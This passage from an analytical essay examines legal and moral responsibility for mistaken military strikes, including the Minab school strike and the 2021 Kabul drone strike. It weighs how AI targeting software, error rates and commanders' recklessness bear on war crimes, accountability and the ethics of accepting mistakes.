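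Some lawyers who are highly critical of the war also doubt the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and says the United States undoubtedly committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

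One difficulty is that the crime may not fit the facts. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. If US officers believed that the building belonged to the Iranian navy, they aimed at something specific and were wrong about what it was. The mission could answer that an attacker who does not bother to find out what a building is has not really directed the attack at a military objective. That argument is plausible, but it stretches the rule, which usually covers acts such as shelling a whole town to hit a few scattered soldiers.

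Others think it is too early even to conclude that the strike broke the law. One open letter on the war argued that it probably did, and that it might be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. A reply on Just Security objected that a mistake violates the law only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances, and that judging this requires a fuller inquiry. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues more generally that this law cannot give the public the immediate clarity it wants after civilians die.

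The objection was reasonable in March, but it is weaker now that officials have described years of visible changes to the site, a warning on the record and a senior officer's approval. The Pentagon could still have evidence that makes the mistake look more reasonable, but if so, it has a strong reason to publish that evidence.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. A state can break the rules through carelessness, but a person generally commits a war crime only with a guilty state of mind. An officer who attacks a building knowing that it is a school acts with intent. One who recognises a substantial risk that it is a school, and attacks without a good reason for taking that risk, is reckless. One who attacks without considering the possibility, when a competent officer would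 have, is negligent.

Lawyers agree that intent is enough for a war crime and that ordinary negligence is not, but they disagree about recklessness. Human Rights Watch (2026) includes it in its definition of war crimes, and the judges in the Galić case held that "wilfully" attacking civilians covers recklessness but not mere negligence. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter. It generally requires a person to intend a result or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", a phrase the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. The statute also has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so a prosecutor would have to charge a different crime.

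Amnesty International (2026) applied these categories to Minab soon after the strike. It argued that if the attackers failed to recognise the school, they were grossly negligent and seriously violated the law. If they knew that a school stood beside the base and attacked without taking all feasible precautions, they acted recklessly, and investigators should treat the attack as a possible war crime. The UN mission found recklessness without publishing evidence that anyone knew about the school. Its conclusion therefore depends on whether ignoring an obviously old record amounts to awareness of a substantial risk.

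Knowing an error rate makes it easier to prove that someone was reckless rather than merely negligent, but it does not automatically prove intent. An officer who approves one strike from a list that is 90 percent accurate expects the target to be a fighter. A commander who approves 100 such strikes without further checks can be almost sure that at least one will hit the wrong person, because the chance that all 100 names are right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A prosecutor could argue that this commander met the test of virtual certainty, even though an officer who approved only one strike did not.

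On its own, the argument would also condemn careful commanders. A careful commander whose force misidentified only one target in 1,000, after every feasible check, would still be almost certain to make a mistake in 13,000 strikes. Few lawyers would call that campaign criminal for this reason. Unlike the careful commander, the other left out checks that could have found the mistakes. Knowing the error rate therefore matters most when a commander also knows a practical way to reduce it and decides not to use it.

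This gives commanders a reason not to measure error rates, because one who measures a 10 percent error rate and carries on may look reckless, while one who never measures may look merely negligent. The law partly offsets this incentive. Refusing to measure can itself breach the duty to verify, and a court may treat someone who deliberately avoided learning the error rate as having known it. A commander who measures the rate and then orders better checks is in the safest legal position.

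National law can still punish negligence, as US military law does with negligent dereliction of duty and negligent homicide. In practice, penalties for targeting errors have been mild. In 2015 the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a different building and attacked it, killing 42 people. Military investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, and 16 people received administrative or disciplinary penalties. The military said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. If the Pentagon takes the same view of Minab, its disagreement with the UN mission will be as much about recklessness as about the facts.

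An international trial over Minab is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case. The United States could veto a referral. The court claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine has joined, but Israel disputes that claim.

### Commanders, testers and suppliers

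Commanders have the main responsibility because they plan and decide on attacks. This includes both the senior officer who approves a list and sets the checks and the officer who approves each strike. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This "should have known" test concerns crimes by people, so it does not apply if every subordinate made an honest mistake. A prosecutor would then have to prove that the commander personally committed a crime.

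Responsibility can extend to political leaders who remove safeguards, though it is harder to prove. An article on Lawfare urged the Pentagon's investigators to consider whether Hegseth's cuts to the civilian-harm teams had helped make the strike on the school possible. A prosecutor would need to connect those cuts to the strike and show what Hegseth knew about the danger.

Testers do not normally decide on attacks, so a tester who honestly reports a 10 percent error rate has done the job, even if a commander then misuses the result. A tester who invents a better figure could face military discipline, and perhaps a charge of assisting a crime if the tester knew that commanders would use the figure to attack civilians. Most failures would fall between these extremes. For example, a test report might give an overall error rate without mentioning that the tests took place in a desert. Such a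 report would probably matter in law mainly as evidence of what the commander could have known.

Suppliers are even further from the decision to attack. Palantir's position that it was not responsible for the underlying data may settle a contract dispute with the Pentagon, but a state cannot transfer its duties under the law of war to a company by contract. Employees could be liable if they knowingly assisted a war crime. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies, however, and it generally requires that an employee acted for the purpose of assisting the crime.

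Civil lawsuits are difficult too. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, a military supplier is generally not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. The last condition gives a company a good reason to disclose its error rates, but it helps American service members more than foreign victims. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over the Iranian airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The victims' families had sued the US government and companies that helped build the ship's combat system, but the court held that neither owed them a duty of care in wartime combat.

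The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not prosecutors can convict anyone. If its forces fail to take feasible precautions, the state must compensate for the harm, even without proof that a particular officer was reckless. Iran brought a claim against the United States over the airliner at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

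## The moral argument over accepting errors

The law sets no maximum error rate, so how many mistakes a force may accept is also a moral question. The best argument for using a system with known errors is that people make mistakes too. If, in every 100 strikes, human analysts pick the wrong person 10 times and analysts using software do so 5 times, a force that refuses the software hits 5 more innocent people.

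The roboticist Ron Arkin has made a version of this argument for years. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a group that campaigns against weapons that target people autonomously, quotes a summary of his view that such machines would not seek revenge or get angry or scared. In 2021 a US government commission concluded that well-designed and tested autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law of war, a claim that Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) reports and then criticises. These defenders are mostly discussing autonomous weapons, but the argument should hold at least as well for decision support, where a person can still catch the machine's mistakes.

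Some members of the Maven team agreed. Kraus reports that one, who had seen US forces attack their own side by mistake in 2011, said, "The machine can't be worse than a human". A Google engineer who had opposed the project answered that people who promise AI will save lives "don't really specify how".

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. It killed three men and seven children, all civilians, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). The strike did not involve Maven. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Corolla. In a press briefing, General Kenneth McKenzie of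 U.S. Central Command (2021) said that as many as six drones were watching a suspected Islamic State compound when a white Corolla stopped there. The military then followed the car for eight hours.

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a California-based aid group. He spent the day driving colleagues around, collecting a laptop and loading containers of water to take home. According to *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), a New York Times article based on the military's own documents, analysts took a carefully loaded package for explosives and an "erratic route" for an attempt to avoid surveillance.

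Most of what they saw fitted an ordinary driver almost as well as a bomber. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the first stop there was a 5 percent chance that the car was part of an attack. Analysts then saw four separate things, each 1.5 times as likely if it was:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 1.5^4 \approx 0.27 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{0.27}{1.27} \approx 21\%$$

Even after eight hours, the driver would probably have been innocent. People who already expect a bomber can easily treat each of those observations as strong proof. This is confirmation bias, which the Pentagon's investigation named as one cause of the strike.

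A Maven team member later claimed that AI on drone feeds would have saved the ten people killed. To do that, the software would have had to prevent one of two mistakes: missing the children or misidentifying the driver.

Software might well have helped the strike team notice the children. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says they were visible on the video two minutes before the launch, although the lead investigator called them "100 percent not obvious". In another operation, Maven found a shepherd on video in less than a second. But in Kabul, CIA analysts reportedly had signs that children were there, and the warning did not reach the strike team in time. If software had an 80 percent chance of noticing a child, the alert had an 80 percent chance of reaching the right person, and that person had a 70 percent chance of holding fire,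 the chance of stopping the launch would have been only 45 percent. The team might also have attacked the car later, on an empty road, because it still believed that Ahmadi was a threat.

The case is weaker for the driver, Ahmadi. Object-recognition software would correctly have reported a Corolla, some men and some containers. The strike team did not know that one of his stops was the aid group's office. That fact would have been more useful, but a camera algorithm could not have supplied it. A platform that combined many sources could have, if somebody had recorded the address, though such records can be out of date, as one was at Minab.

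The Pentagon could test the claim about Kabul by running the August 2021 version of Maven on recorded video from Kabul and several hundred other operations, then showing the results to analysts who did not know what had happened. It would count the mistaken strikes the analysts would have prevented, the real attackers they would have let go and any new wrong targets they would have chosen. Kabul alone proves little, because supporters picked it after the fact, and a critic could pick Barisha, where a Maven detection apparently led to an attack on civilians.

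### Fewer errors per strike, more strikes

An air force that carries out 100 strikes with a 10 percent error rate hits 10 wrong targets. If software halves the error rate to 5 percent but allows 1,000 strikes, the air force hits 50 wrong targets. Halving the error rate reduces the number of mistakes only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

The number of strikes can grow greatly. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, the United States hit more targets in the first 100 hours of the 2026 Iran war than the coalition against Islamic State did in its first six months of bombing. That pace was at least 44 times faster, so the error rate would have had to be 44 times lower to keep the number of mistakes per day the same. Software does not explain the whole difference, since a national army has far more bases and equipment to bomb than Islamic State had. In Somalia, most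 of the rise in civilian deaths after Maven arrived also came from additional strikes.

The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that the promise of precision contributes to such growth by helping governments accept a broader idea of whom they may attack, where and when. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes, since in Somalia the Trump administration loosened the rules before the software arrived.

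Defenders can reply that the additional strikes also do some good. In the example, the larger campaign hits 950 correct targets instead of 90. The extra 860 come with 40 more mistakes, or about 21 correct strikes per mistake, compared with 9 in the smaller campaign. The larger campaign could easily save more innocent people than it killed if those 860 targets were missile launchers about to fire at cities, but it probably would not if they were the junior militants whom one Israeli officer called "garbage targets".

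The objection about the number of strikes is therefore to how commanders use better software, not to the software itself. If better software halves the error rate, a commander can keep the number of strikes the same and make half as many mistakes. The armed forces described so far mostly used their software to carry out more strikes.

### The missing human error rate

An armed force can say that a machine errs less than people only if it knows how often people err, and few forces do. Journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, according to Just Security.

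The gap is large enough to reverse a comparison. Suppose that 5 percent of the strikes made with a new system killed civilians. The system would look nearly eight times worse than the old method if judged against the official record, but four times better if judged against the journalists' figure. Neither figure measures only misidentification, because some of the civilians died near a real target, though Khan and Gopal attributed many of the deaths to flawed or outdated intelligence.

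The Kabul strike shows how a mistake can stay out of the record. Khan reports that within three hours of the strike, analysts had concluded that at least three children were dead. Central Command said publicly that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, and three days later the top American general called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the mistake a week after The New York Times published an investigation based on video and interviews in Kabul. A similar strike in a remote part of Somalia or Yemen would be much less likely to get such attention, and might be counted as a success.

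Critics of AI also lack a human error rate to compare with, so they cannot assume that analysts working alone would do better. In one of the few direct comparisons, soldiers scored 84 percent and Maven 60 percent, but the comparison covered only the recognition of objects such as tanks.

Even a good comparison of averages would not settle which method to use. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) explain in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that a system can beat the human average and still make mistakes no person would, because it relies on statistical patterns and has no common sense.

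If a force requires a person and a machine to agree on each target, it can help that they make different mistakes. Suppose that analysts would wrongly approve as targets 10 percent of the civilians they consider, that software would approve 5 percent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both would approve only 0.5 percent of the civilians. This benefit disappears if the analysts accept whatever the software suggests, or if both rely on the same bad record. The argument from human error is therefore strongest when people keep judging for themselves, which is also when the software saves the least time.

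### Errors that a force expects

*Mistakes in War* (2024) notes that officials usually describe mistaken killings as sad but inevitable. But a commander who approves a target list with a known 10 percent error rate expects some such deaths. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that this matters even to the person who dies.

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) imagines a demolition worker, Allie, who blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one case, workers had checked the building and Allie thought there was a 1 percent chance that someone was inside. In another, Allie heard a voice that might have been a television and put the chance at 80 percent. Lazar thinks the second killing is itself a worse wrong, whereas many philosophers would say that Allie is more to blame in the second case but that what happens to Bruce is equally bad in both.

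Part of the reason is respect. If Allie goes ahead at an 80 percent risk of killing an innocent person, she treats avoiding that death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. If she goes ahead at a 1 percent risk, she could still value avoiding it at up to 100 times the profit. The other part is security. Someone who proceeds at 80 percent would also proceed at every lower risk, so Bruce's survival depends much more on luck.

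Lazar applies the same reasoning to mistaken identity, with a man on a roof whose camera looks like a sniper's rifle. It can also be applied to a target list. Let *B* be the value of killing a real militant and *V* the value of not killing an innocent person. A commander who attacks someone with a 90 percent chance of being a militant must think that

$$0.9\,B \ge 0.1\,V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V \le 9\,B$$

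The commander therefore values an innocent life at no more than nine times the death of one militant, not counting anyone else in the house. That might be defensible if the target is a senior militant planning a massacre, but it puts a very low value on an innocent life if the target is a junior member whom officers hardly thought worth an analyst's time.

Not knowing which names were wrong does not excuse the commander. Lazar considers a version in which any of ten people might be the one inside the building, so the risk to Bruce is only 8 percent. Allie still wrongs Bruce just as much, because what matters is the risk of killing an innocent person, whoever that is.

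A defender can answer, as in the legal debate about recklessness, that even a careful army expects some mistakes in a long campaign. Lazar's principle seems to condemn careful commanders almost as much as reckless ones if it is applied to the approval of the whole campaign, but if it is applied to each strike, a careful commander's risk is small and the wrong is much less grave. Judging each strike seems fairer, because otherwise a commander could make a policy look better by dividing it among several officers.

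Lazar measures risk by what the person acting sincerely believes. On this view, the Kabul strike may have been a less serious wrong than using a list with a known 10 percent error rate, since the strike team thought it was stopping a bomber. But the victims' families lost just as much in either case. Chapa, writing on the ethics of proportionality, suggests judging blame by the evidence someone had, and whether the resulting harms were just by the facts. The facts are the better guide to compensation, since a victim's family should not lose it because an officer was sincere.

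### How certain a soldier must be

Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about how certain someone must be before killing. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) says that leading states and many scholars use a "Balancing Approach", in which the required certainty depends on the military and humanitarian stakes. Haque objects that this can allow soldiers to kill people who are probably civilians.

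In the Kabul example, take the invented 21 percent chance from above that the driver is guilty, and suppose that a bomb would kill 100 people at the airport. If the team holds fire, the expected number of deaths is 21. If it fires, ten people die. Simple balancing therefore favours the strike, even though the driver is almost four times as likely to be innocent as guilty. The result also depends heavily on the other defences. The military had closed the airport gates, and if that meant a bomb would kill only 20 people, the expected number of deaths from holding fire would be about four, and balancing would rule out the strike.

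Haque argues that soldiers must at least reasonably believe that a target is a combatant before attacking. Above that minimum, Haque considers both the stakes and the difference between killing someone and failing to save someone. Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, replies that the minimum should be a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the target is more likely than not a combatant, and gives little weight to the difference between killing and letting die when soldiers have special duties to protect one another. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, rejects a fixed threshold like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" and prefers to build moral rules into a calculation of risks.

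The last column shows how these views differ when applied to a suspected junior militant who is asleep at home and whose name comes from a list that is 90 percent accurate.

| View | Certainty required | Attack on the strength of the list alone |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Approach | Varies with the stakes | Allowed if the target is valuable enough |
| Haque | Reasonable belief, and nearly always conclusive reason if the person poses no immediate threat | Forbidden |
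| Ferzan | More likely than not | Passes this test, though other rules may forbid it |
| Lazar | No fixed level | Hard to justify for a target of little value |

Haque's standard fits this case best, because so little would be lost by waiting. Ferzan's is more persuasive at a checkpoint, where a soldier has seconds to decide and comrades may die.

The rules for the Kabul strike required "reasonable certainty", while those for many other US drone strikes required "near certainty". A lower standard is easier to defend when an attack seems imminent. However, Khan reports that, according to one person investigators interviewed, new intelligence before the launch indicated that the attack would come the next day. The team was worried about losing the car, which was a real concern but a weaker reason for accepting doubt than an imminent attack.

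### Who gains and who bears the risk

Speed mostly benefits the force that uses the software, while civilians on the other side suffer most of the mistakes. An army that bombs a suspect's home after a 20-second check saves its analysts' time and may protect its soldiers, but the suspect's neighbours gain nothing and have no say in what error rate the army accepts.

Haque argues that soldiers must take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty. They must then take further precautions unless these would increase the danger to themselves substantially more than they would reduce the danger to civilians. If they cannot or will not do this, they must hold their fire. For example, if watching a house for another hour raised the risk of a soldier's death by 1 in 10,000 and cut the risk of killing a civilian by 1 in 20, they would have to keep watching.

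Some people think an army owes more to its own soldiers than to foreign civilians, particularly if the soldiers are conscripts. Lazar (2015) defends the usual view that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, partly because civilians are more likely to be innocent. Tadros (2018), in *The Moral Distinction between Combatants and Noncombatants*, doubts that this holds in general and prefers a narrower principle that covers only intentional killing by those with just aims. Even someone who values a soldier's life at several times a foreign civilian's should accept the extra hour in the example, because it lowers the civilian's risk by 500 times as much as it raises the soldier's.

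The objection is weaker for Kabul than for Lavender, because those at risk from a bomb included thousands of Afghans around the airport. But the choice of who would bear the risk of a mistake was still one-sided. US forces could partly protect themselves by closing the gates, though this would slow the evacuation, while the family in the courtyard did not know it was in danger. Armed forces can compensate families afterwards, but by January 2023 none of Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received money from the US government.

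### When everyone relies on someone else

In a long chain of people, each can reasonably assume that someone else has done the checking. The analyst trusts the database, the commander trusts the analyst, and the supplier says the data belong to the customer. Renic and Schwarz think systems of this kind weaken moral restraint. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in mass violence. When an authority approves the killing, individuals feel less need to judge it. Routine then gives them fewer moments to doubt what they are doing, and classifying the victims leads them to see those victims as less than human.

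Their examples include the Vietnam War, where US commanders measured success by the number of enemy dead and soldiers came to treat almost anyone in peasant clothing as an enemy. They also cite the American drone programme. An intelligence source said its targets became just a "selector", an identifier such as a phone number, and President Obama said the machinery of it "started becoming too easy".

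Renic and Schwarz wrote about autonomous weapons. In Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz extends the criticism to systems such as Lavender, which keep a person in the chain but push that person to act faster and on a larger scale. Prindle Institute's *Military AI and the Illusion of Authority* quotes an Israeli source who described something close to what Kelman meant by routine, saying that even when an attack was averted, "you immediately move on to the next target".

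The philosopher Deane Baker and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller reply that machines decide nothing, and that people remain responsible because they choose the rules and choose to use the system. Renic and Schwarz agree, but consider this incomplete because those people may not understand how a trained model reached its answer. They also concede that angry and frightened soldiers commit many atrocities, but worry that software will replace some of this emotional violence with a more dispassionate kind. Schwarz and Renic continued the argument with Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

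The historical cases show that routine can weaken restraint, but not how often it does. Renic and Schwarz chose some of the worst episodes on record, and they acknowledge that armies also systematise their work in harmless ways. The laws of war are themselves a system that makes soldiers' behaviour more predictable.

People can also escape accountability when no AI is involved. After the Kabul strike, McKenzie said he was fully responsible. The Pentagon's investigation found no violation of law, and by mid-December 2021 the military had decided to hold nobody accountable. Human Rights Watch objected in *US* (2021) that the strike team had not taken all feasible steps to avoid the deaths. Responsibility could be clearer than it was in Kabul if software were introduced with a written error limit and a named officer who approved it. For this to work, the officer would have to face consequences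 when the limit proved too high or commanders ignored it.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, and would leave others almost untouched.

| Dispute | What evidence could show | What it could not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Would AI have prevented the Kabul strike? | How often the software stops mistaken strikes on recorded video | Almost nothing |
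| Does AI reduce mistaken killings? | Error rates with and without software, and the number of strikes | Whether the additional strikes were worth the additional deaths |
| Is 90 percent certainty enough to kill? | Whether 90 percent is accurate, and what another hour of checking would add | How much certainty an innocent person is owed |
| How much risk should soldiers take? | How much danger a delay causes | How to weigh a soldier's life against a foreign civilian's |
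| Does AI weaken responsibility? | Whether officers reject fewer targets, and whether anyone answers for mistakes | Whether it is wrong in itself to kill people by classification |

Arkin and his critics disagree largely about facts. Both want fewer atrocities, but they make different predictions about how machines will affect the people who use them. Haque and Ferzan could agree on every fact about a strike and still disagree about whether it was permissible. A prior moral question is whether the war has a just aim. If it does not, killing a real militant may bring no moral benefit to weigh against the mistakes, and even a very low error rate would not justify the strikes.

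People often present a factual dispute as one about values, or the reverse. An officer who says that war requires hard choices may be assuming that a check would take too long, which a trial could test in a day. A critic who demands a lower error rate may object to the strikes at any error rate, so better software would not change the critic's mind. The claim that people make more mistakes than machines is factual, and the armed forces that rely on it have the video, strike records and staff to test it.
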